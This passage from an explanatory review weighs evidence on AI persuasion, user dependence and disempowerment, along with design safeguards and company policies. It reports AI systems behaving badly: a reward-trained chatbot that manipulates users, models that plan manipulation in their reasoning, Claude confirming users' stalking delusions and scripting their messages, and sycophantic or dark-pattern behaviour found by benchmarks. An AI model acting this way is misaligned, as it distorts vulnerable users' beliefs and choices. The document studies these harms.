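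This difference matters on Klenk's account, which defines manipulation as influence exerted without regard to whether it reveals reasons to people. The booking chatbot fits that definition because its training rewarded approval however the chatbot obtained it. An accidental slant fits it less clearly, and "bias" is a more accurate name for it. Such a slant can still distort people's beliefs, and a company can still have a duty to correct it.

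Williams and colleagues looked for signs that their models had intentions of their own in the reasoning the models wrote before replying. Some of this reasoning described a plan to manipulate users, nearly always for the users' supposed benefit. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and training seemed to have taught these models to justify whatever earned a reward. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

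We don't need an answer to hold people responsible for the rewards they choose, because they can foresee some of the effects. Before 2024, a developer who trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings might have been surprised when it began to flatter or mislead people. A developer who does the same now, without checking how the model treats its most trusting users, is being careless with those users, even if nobody at the company wants to manipulate anyone.

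## How large are the effects in everyday use and across a population?

Experiments on AI influence measure how a conversation, a feed or a shop affects people who have agreed to take part. To estimate the effect on a whole country, researchers would also need to know how many people encounter the influence, how often, what else they hear and how long the change lasts. They have measured little of this directly, so the best available estimate combines arithmetic with a few studies of real use.

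### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Researchers pay participants to spend about ten minutes on a topic they did not choose. At home, someone uninterested in a chatbot's case for nationalising the railways can close the chat after one line. People who do seek out a political chatbot often agree with it already, which leaves it less room to change their minds. They also hear rival arguments from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns, and most of any change in their views fades within months.

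The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds two reasons for caution. Distributing a message often costs more than producing it, so cheap text removes only part of a campaign's expense. People also have more to lose from a mistaken belief in real life than in a survey. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little evidence that people had widely shared the AI-generated material. On social media, AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading. These findings could understate the problem, since AI text is hard to recognise and the companies were investigating misuse of products like their own.

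Mass persuasion was weak long before AI. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and contact with voters had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns could change minds if they reached voters months ahead, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. Still, a leaflet is much less persuasive than a ten-minute conversation, and no campaign could afford to send a skilled canvasser to every voter.

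### From one conversation to a population

If a share *r* of the population has a conversation that moves opinions by an average of *e* points, and nobody else changes, the population average moves by *r* × *e*. In the contests between AI and skilled human persuaders, *e* was 12.9 points immediately after the conversation and 1.9 points at the follow-up, typically ten months later. If a tenth of the population had one such conversation, the average would move by 0.1 × 12.9 = 1.29 points at first, and 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 points would remain at the follow-up. Given the uncertainty in the follow-up result, the remaining effect could be from 0.04 to 0.33 points.

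| Who has the conversation | Shift at once (points) | Shift about ten months later (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of the population | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |
| 10%, while an equally persuasive opponent reaches another 8% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Everyone, but with a tenth of the effect | 1.29 | 0.19 |

An AI system's effect on a population depends as much on its reach as on its persuasive power. A campaign chatbot that only 2% of people open achieves little, however good its arguments are. If everyone used an assistant with a slight slant, it would shift average opinion as far as a purpose-built persuader that was ten times as persuasive but reached only one person in ten.

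If an opponent had the same tools and reach, the average shift would be zero, but people would still have changed their minds. If each side reached a different tenth of the population, a fifth of all people would move by about 13 points on average, half in each direction. The country could end up more divided with no change in its average opinion. And if either side manipulated people, the other side's success would not undo the wrong done to them.

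The effect of repeated conversations is harder to estimate. In the earlier study of 76,977 people, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose the same tenth of the population talks to a persuasive chatbot once a month, and 40% of the effect survives until the next conversation. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the population average falls from 1.29 points just after a conversation to 0.52 just before the next. If the effects add up in full, each person's shift eventually peaks at 12.9/(1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points, and the population average moves between 2.15 and 0.86 points. It seems unlikely that the effects would add up in full, because people have probably heard the best arguments by the third month, but researchers have yet to test this.

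A change in attitude also doesn't always change a vote. Someone who warms to a candidate from 20 points to 30 will still vote for the other one. In the American election experiment, about one person in 25 reported a change in voting intention. At that rate, if a tenth of voters had such a conversation, 0.4% of the electorate would change their intention. If all of them switched from one main candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.8 percentage points, and by less if the effect had faded before election day. That would not change the result of most elections, but it could decide a very close one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

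### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Most people talk to a chatbot because they want help, and no campaign is involved. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for threats to agency in 1.5 million of these ordinary consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on those values. Empowerment in this sense is close to autonomy, but it also requires accurate beliefs.

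The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A doctor who explains a patient's illness and controls her prescriptions also has this kind of potential, but may never misuse it.

A small Claude model first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" shows mild potential, and handing over decisions in many areas of life shows severe potential. In tests, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose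 standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" would pass even if the human rated the conversation "moderate".

A summary of the study by Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
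| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in under 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of the total. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking for marriage advice.

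In the worst cases, Claude told people over dozens of exchanges that their suspicions of being stalked or watched were "CONFIRMED". Usually, users brought the belief and asked Claude to agree, Claude did, and they built on its answer. Other users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word and say how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next line. Anthropic concludes that people gave up control voluntarily and that Claude went along instead of redirecting them. Reducing flattery might therefore not be enough, since a model can write someone's breakup message without flattering anyone.

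The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had turned into harm, such as regret or action on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably lower bounds, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong, and people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false.

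Other features of the method could inflate the results. The classifier had only the user's account, so it could not determine whether a partner whom Claude called abusive really was. If he was, a clear answer may have helped the user see her situation accurately. The study also did not compare the results with what people would have done without Claude. Some would have sent a worse message, or taken the same suspicions to an online forum that agreed with them.

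Rates per conversation are also easy to mistake for rates per person. If someone had 500 conversations a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential to distort her beliefs, she would have a 32% chance of at least one such conversation that year. If a small group of people had all the severe conversations and no others, only about one user in 1,300 would be affected. The share of users affected is probably much nearer the second figure, because the risk rose sharply with signs of vulnerability, attachment and dependence. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not measure that share.

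Even low rates produce large totals. Assuming 100 million chatbot conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that 76,000 of them involve severe potential to distort beliefs. But the estimate applies Claude's rate to other companies' products, whose models and users may differ.

### Trends and ratings

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects does not fully explain the increase. But as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may send fewer complaints about bad code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. People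 may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The increase therefore does not establish that Claude became more disempowering.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user than to others. Approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or judgement, but stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on approval ratings would therefore get some warning about messages people regretted, but none about false beliefs.

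Sharma and colleagues then checked whether this approval carries over into training. They used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose among 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much raise or lower the share of disempowering ones, whereas raw user ratings might have pushed Claude towards taking over people's decisions.

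### Dependence over weeks and months

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some of them had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal matters, while the others had carried on as usual. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in dependence, loneliness or problematic use, but with only 69 and 45 people in the groups, they could easily have missed a modest one.

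Problematic use is use that someone finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree".

The reason people used AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Problematic use correlated at 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and at 0.44 with frequency of use. People who wanted to use AI as an escape in 2024 scored about half a point higher a year later than those who did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that companies could watch for users shifting towards emotional use instead of counting hours.

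That advice may be sound, but part of the correlation comes from how the researchers measured problematic use. Their scale includes turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is nearly the same as using it to manage feelings. They also measured both in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The 35 people from the original experiment who did not complete the follow-up were more impulsive than those who did, and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition (74% compared with 47%). The follow-up may therefore have missed some of the people most at risk.

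Two shorter studies give more cause for concern. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) discusses a study conducted with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from other people had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. These are stated preferences, so they don't show that people contacted their friends less. Shi and Fang argue that people often come to rely on AI for comfort by accident, when they find that a chatbot they use for work is also comforting to talk to.

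The other study, *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), also lasted four weeks. The participants who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonely may have turned to the chatbot more. The International AI Safety Report cites evidence that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. It describes research on AI companions as mixed, with some studies finding that they reduce loneliness.

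It is unclear whether researchers are measuring dependence on chatbots correctly. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared standard dependence scales with young adults' own accounts of depending on chatbots and found that the two did not fully match, particularly on time spent. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for work may score as dependent without feeling dependent, or may feel dependent in a way the scale does not cover.

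The best figures on the prevalence of the most serious cases come from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, which estimated that about 0.15% of the chatbot's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about a million people, based on the International AI Safety Report's figure of 700 million weekly users. The estimate does not show how many of them this attachment harmed, or how they would have fared without ChatGPT.

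### What international assessments conclude

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concludes that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. It also concludes that there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in practice, or more effective than what people write themselves. The contests with champion debaters have since strengthened the first conclusion, but they were also experiments, so they don't change the second.

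On autonomy, the report finds early evidence of harm to some skills and of emotional dependence in some users. It also describes a tendency to accept automated answers too readily. In one experiment, 2,784 people labelling data with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The report says small losses of autonomy might add up until they affect whole societies, but calls such possibilities "highly speculative" at present.

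The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, is more pessimistic. It states that AI makes persuasive content easier to produce and target at scale, and that this contributes to gradually eroding the shared reality on which public trust and democratic debate depend. It also links sycophantic replies to several severe mental-health incidents, including deaths. The executive summary does not quantify the erosion, and more persuasive content could still have only small effects on opinion if people ignore most of it. The two assessments are also not fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel behind the other.

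In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The risks included the loss of human agency and autonomy, but the experts did not rate it among the five most severe, which included the concentration of power and false information.

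The experts also estimated the chance that each of the 24 risks would lead to catastrophe, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They put it above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. Loss of agency was not among those five, so their estimate for it lies between about 5% and 10%. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

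Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. They are especially hard to interpret for agency. Experts can imagine what a million deaths would mean, but they could easily disagree about when a loss of autonomy becomes catastrophic. The study is better evidence of how experts rank the risks than of how likely each risk is. An expert worried about manipulation could also have expressed that worry when rating false information or power.

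### A few providers and many small decisions

The average effect of AI advice on individuals can understate its effect on a population, because people who ask the same model can all get the same slant. Suppose a million people each ask a different friend how to vote, and each friend's slant is random and independent, typically 10 points in one direction or the other. The slants almost cancel out, leaving an average of about 10/√1,000,000 = 0.01 points. If the same people all ask one AI model with a slant of 2 points, the average is 2 points, so the public as a whole gets far more biased advice even though each person's advice is typically less biased than a friend's.

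People already shared slants before AI, because friends influence one another and newspapers and broadcasters give millions of people the same slant. A few AI companies now have a position similar to that of newspapers and broadcasters, but in private conversations, where other people cannot easily hear what the model said. According to the United Nations panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. These companies decide which causes a model will argue for, which it will refuse, and how it describes each side. The main reason to expect small effects from outside campaigns is that they struggle to reach people. That reason does not apply to the owner of a popular assistant, because users come to it.

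Cheap persuasion can also give more people influence. A tenants' association that could never afford a lobbyist can now produce a well-argued case in an afternoon. The International AI Safety Report cites a study estimating that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves. That advantage may shrink once everyone uses AI, but the gap between people who write badly and people who write well would still be narrower. Competition between companies also makes it harder for one provider to impose a view, as do models that anyone can download. Both help less if the models have similar slants, as they seem to on many American political questions.

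*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without a takeover, a hostile AI or a single dramatic advance. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, as employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and culture needs people to make it. If AI does more of this work because it is cheaper or better, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Replacing people can make sense for those who do it, and anyone who refuses loses out to competitors.

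Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagine how this might begin. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her view, she loses a little influence. Now suppose thousands of residents do the same, the council uses AI to summarise the comments, and councillors read only the summary. Everyone has saved time, but a small slant in the drafting or the summary could change the decision, and nobody involved would have a reason to look for it.

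This scenario depends on a long chain of assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such arguments for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. People can also respond along the way, for example by turning up at a council meeting when they feel ignored or demanding that officials read what they send. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each response becomes harder as institutions come to depend on AI, and that people may not notice the loss until they try to reverse it. Rates of disempowerment in individual conversations can't settle this dispute, because a council could stop listening to residents even if every comment AI wrote for them was accurate.

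## Which design measures and company safeguards protect users' choices?

A chatbot's design can affect whether people notice an influence, think before accepting advice, and control what a system shows them, though it can't make a council listen to its residents. The best-tested measures are labels, warnings and prompts to think first. In experiments, telling people they are dealing with AI hardly weakens its influence, but telling them it is trying to persuade them can weaken that influence considerably.

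### Labels that say "AI"

Labeling a message as AI-written is meant to keep people from trusting it just because of who they think wrote it. Someone might accept an argument because they believe a policy expert made it, but examine it more closely after learning that an AI model produced it.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval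 −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still be moved by it, so Gallegos and colleagues' comparison of people's opinions before and after reading is a better test of influence.

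People learn even less from an AI label in a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to AI, and 30% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one. Labels may be more useful on pictures and posts in social media feeds, where people often can't tell that AI made them.

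### Warnings about the aim

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue for, how to do so, and that it should hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label, so they had not simply given up on the conversation. They reported more counterarguing and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

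The instruction to hide the goal may have caused much of this suspicion. A campaign that has to disclose its aim has no reason to tell its chatbot to hide it, so an ordinary notice might work less well. The notice also depends on the operator being truthful about what it told the chatbot to do.

A general warning can help even if nobody knows what a particular chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that argued about politics, some participants read a short text explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. This reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the second result fell just short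 of statistical significance. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), averaging the percentage reductions across topics. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point shift they estimate for people who saw no warning. The two averages probably weight the experiments differently. Warnings seem to work, but the 48% figure may overstate their effect.

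Warnings do not always work. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning did not significantly reduce sponsored choices, and warnings also failed to stop biased autocomplete from shifting people's views. One possible explanation is that people with a political opinion have a position to defend, while shoppers without a favourite book do not. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed the policy.

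Warnings could also make people resist good arguments. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with AI conversations designed to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially reduce its effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The effect did fall substantially when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments. A good warning should help people resist one-sided political arguments while still accepting strong evidence, and people may be able to do both.

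However, this conclusion depends on comparing different experiments. The warned group in the conspiracy study had only 132 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate drop in the AI's persuasiveness. The warning also revealed the AI's aim without suggesting that it might be biased. A better test would give the same warning to people talking to either an honest chatbot or a misleading one. If the warning reduced both chatbots' influence equally, it would have made people more stubborn without improving their judgement.

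### Training in advance and alerts at the time

Advance training is meant to help people recognise manipulation. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. The theory holds that exposure to weakened arguments prepares people to resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine containing a weakened germ prepares the body to resist infection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that people need to experience AI's failures as well as read about them.

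Evidence from other media is encouraging but incomplete. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people judge information without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but they became better at telling true from false only when researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

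Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance briefings with alerts in an experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot used scripted manipulation tactics, such as flattery and favouritism towards a brand. Some people learned about these tactics beforehand. For others, a separate AI system, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation and alerted them when it detected a tactic.

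Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Simple alerts reduced this to 53.7%, the only statistically significant effect. When people also had to write a response to each alert, they followed 63.0%. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that advance briefings don't work or that requiring a response weakens the alerts.

Participants rarely reported manipulation in any version, and 80% never did. So the alerts seem to have changed what people did without making them much better at identifying tactics. They might also have made people reject good advice, which would be a serious drawback. People get used to repeated warnings and start to ignore them. Alerts also require the system to read private conversations, though Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a model that could eventually run on the user's own device, which would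 reduce the privacy risk.

### Asking for the user's answer first

Over-reliance needs a different remedy, because people can defer to a system even when it isn't trying to persuade them. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer first.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They relied less on its wrong suggestions when they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it than when it appeared immediately with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase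 cognitive load and worsen performance.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence.

Forcing seems best suited to important decisions that people make rarely. Before recommending a pension fund, Anna's assistant could ask how much risk she wants and what fees she would accept. This would take a minute and give her something to compare the recommendation with. Similar questions before every grocery order would annoy her, and she would probably start clicking through them. Even for her pension, answering first would not tell her that the assistant had left out the cheapest fund.

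### Control over ranking, memory and retention

Users can counter agenda-setting only if their controls change what a system selects. In 2022, researchers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported a test of YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. They estimated that the "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while the "Not interested" button prevented 11%. Someone who presses "Not interested" may believe she has changed her feed when it is mostly the same.

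Stronger controls have drawbacks too. In the experiment with Meta, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material than the usual one. On X, people who switched off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to, so a useful control might need to list those accounts and offer to remove them. Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts with a browser extension, which shows that users could choose a different ranking without waiting for the platform to offer one. In a chatbot, the simplest equivalent would be a complete list of options that Anna could sort by fee or risk.

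Limits on memory could stop a system from using personal information against users. Without users' background information, for example, the simulated therapy chatbot might not have been able to target vulnerable users. But such limits would barely weaken political persuasion, which gains little from personal data. They would also make people repeat themselves, and a well-designed assistant might need to remember a user's addiction to avoid giving harmful advice. Letting people see, correct and delete what the assistant remembers would preserve more of the benefits of memory, though few may do so.

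Users lose less when a company removes manipulative retention features. A companion app could remain friendly without answering goodbyes with guilt or teasing hints. But users might then spend less time in the app, which gives the company a reason to keep such replies.

### Measuring how a model treats people

People should change their minds when they hear good reasons, so making an AI less persuasive doesn't always protect them better. To judge whether influence is acceptable, an auditor can look for manipulative behaviour or for behaviour that supports agency, or compare the opinions people end up with to those they form under fair conditions.

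Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate users against their intentions. They gave 14 models 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

- favouring the developer's own products
- encouraging a false sense of friendship to keep the user coming back
- reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly
- claiming to be human or to have human qualities
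- producing harmful material
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

Three language models judged the replies and found one of these behaviours in 48% of conversations on average. Changed meanings were the most common, appearing in 79% of the relevant tests, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. Because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical record. Like other counts of manipulative behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how much that behaviour affects people.

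In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of agency. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault. For example, when a student asked for help understanding a statistics problem but didn't want to be told the answer, a reply lost seven points for giving the answer and four for not asking guiding questions.

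| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a detailed paragraph | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2 |
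| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0 |

Anthropic's models supported users' agency the most overall but had the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. A model that readily questions its users may both protect them from rash decisions and push them towards conventional goals, so a single overall score could be misleading.

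The scoring depends on debatable views of agency. For example, the benchmark penalises a model that makes a decision about a job offer for the user, though someone who has already thought carefully about the offer may want a clear recommendation. The 468 people who assessed 900 of the replies also often disagreed. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge agreed better with the average person, at 0.58, but that doesn't settle what agency requires.

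The benchmark is useful for noticing changes between model versions. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A company should at least know that it has made such a large change, even if users might welcome a warmer assistant.

### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to measure acceptable influence without deciding which political opinions are correct. Their standard was the deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after the participants receive balanced information, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The change between the two surveys shows how people's opinions move when they have time, information and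 contact with people who disagree.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics were political, such as taxes, voting and energy, and half were about how chatbots should behave. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans each gave their opinions on one topic and then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed the topic, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

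After discussing the topic for an average of about ten minutes, about 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for political issues and 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. These averages overstate the models' influence because they ignore the direction of each change and include the normal variation when people answer a question twice.

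The main test compared the average change in support for each proposal after conversations with AI to the change in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for political issues (p = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the match came from discussing the topic. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

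The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but conversations with AI did not detectably change it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy might explain this, though they did not test it. People in a private chat also don't meet anyone from the other side.

The match with the polls is modest evidence that these models, in their ordinary settings, moved people in broadly the same directions as informed discussion. The polls get their authority from a fair process, but the benchmark compares only results, so it does not show whether the models moved people by fair means. A chatbot could invent statistics and still lead people to the conclusions they would have reached in a deliberative poll.

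A correlation can also miss a consistent slant. Suppose a poll changes support for three proposals by −0.3, 0 and +0.3 points, and a chatbot changes it by +0.7, +1.0 and +1.3. The correlation is 1, although the chatbot pushed every result one point higher and turned the first from a decrease into an increase. An auditor should also report the average difference between the two sets of changes, which here is 1 point.

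Disagreement with a poll also doesn't prove that a model has manipulated people. The model may have more recent facts, and the experts who chose the poll's briefing materials may have been biased. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues on which the facts had changed since the polls. They also used only American polls and participants, and other societies may have different ideas of legitimate influence.

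A useful next step would be to run the benchmark on a chatbot told to manipulate people. If that chatbot matched the polls as well as the ordinary models did, the benchmark would detect manipulation poorly.

Hewitt and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximise scores on their benchmarks, but Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench in training to remove dark patterns. That might help, but a model could learn to pass DarkBench while influencing people in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. The simulated booking chatbot similarly replaced one form of manipulation with another.

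### What AI companies commit to

An AI company can state a rule about manipulation, test whether its models follow it, or enforce a limit by holding back or changing a model that fails. Of the major developers, Google DeepMind has come closest to an enforced limit. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. The company then reviews the model's safeguards before releasing it.

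Experiments like those by Akbulut and colleagues can help determine whether a model is near that threshold. But Google DeepMind both sets the threshold and judges the results. The threshold is also much too high to cover an assistant that steers Anna to an expensive pension fund.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

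OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. That covers some tactics that fact-checking misses, but stating a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, and the company later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for sycophancy.

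Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This test is close to the hidden-influence account, though the ban on exploiting weaknesses also covers open pressure. The honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so they do not prevent it from writing a one-sided essay on request.

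These principles also leave room for businesses to promote their products. A developer could argue that the chatbots in the book experiment were using ordinary sales tactics, even though they gave shoppers an unfair comparison. A clear limit would have to state whether a business may tell a model to make competing products sound worse, and the developer would have to test whether the model refuses.

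Most large companies that use AI don't publicly discuss the risks of over-reliance or loss of human agency. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 large listed companies, including the 100 largest in the world. Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only six acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use, and only four acknowledged the loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector, although banks, shops and insurers also use AI to advise customers. The sample left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

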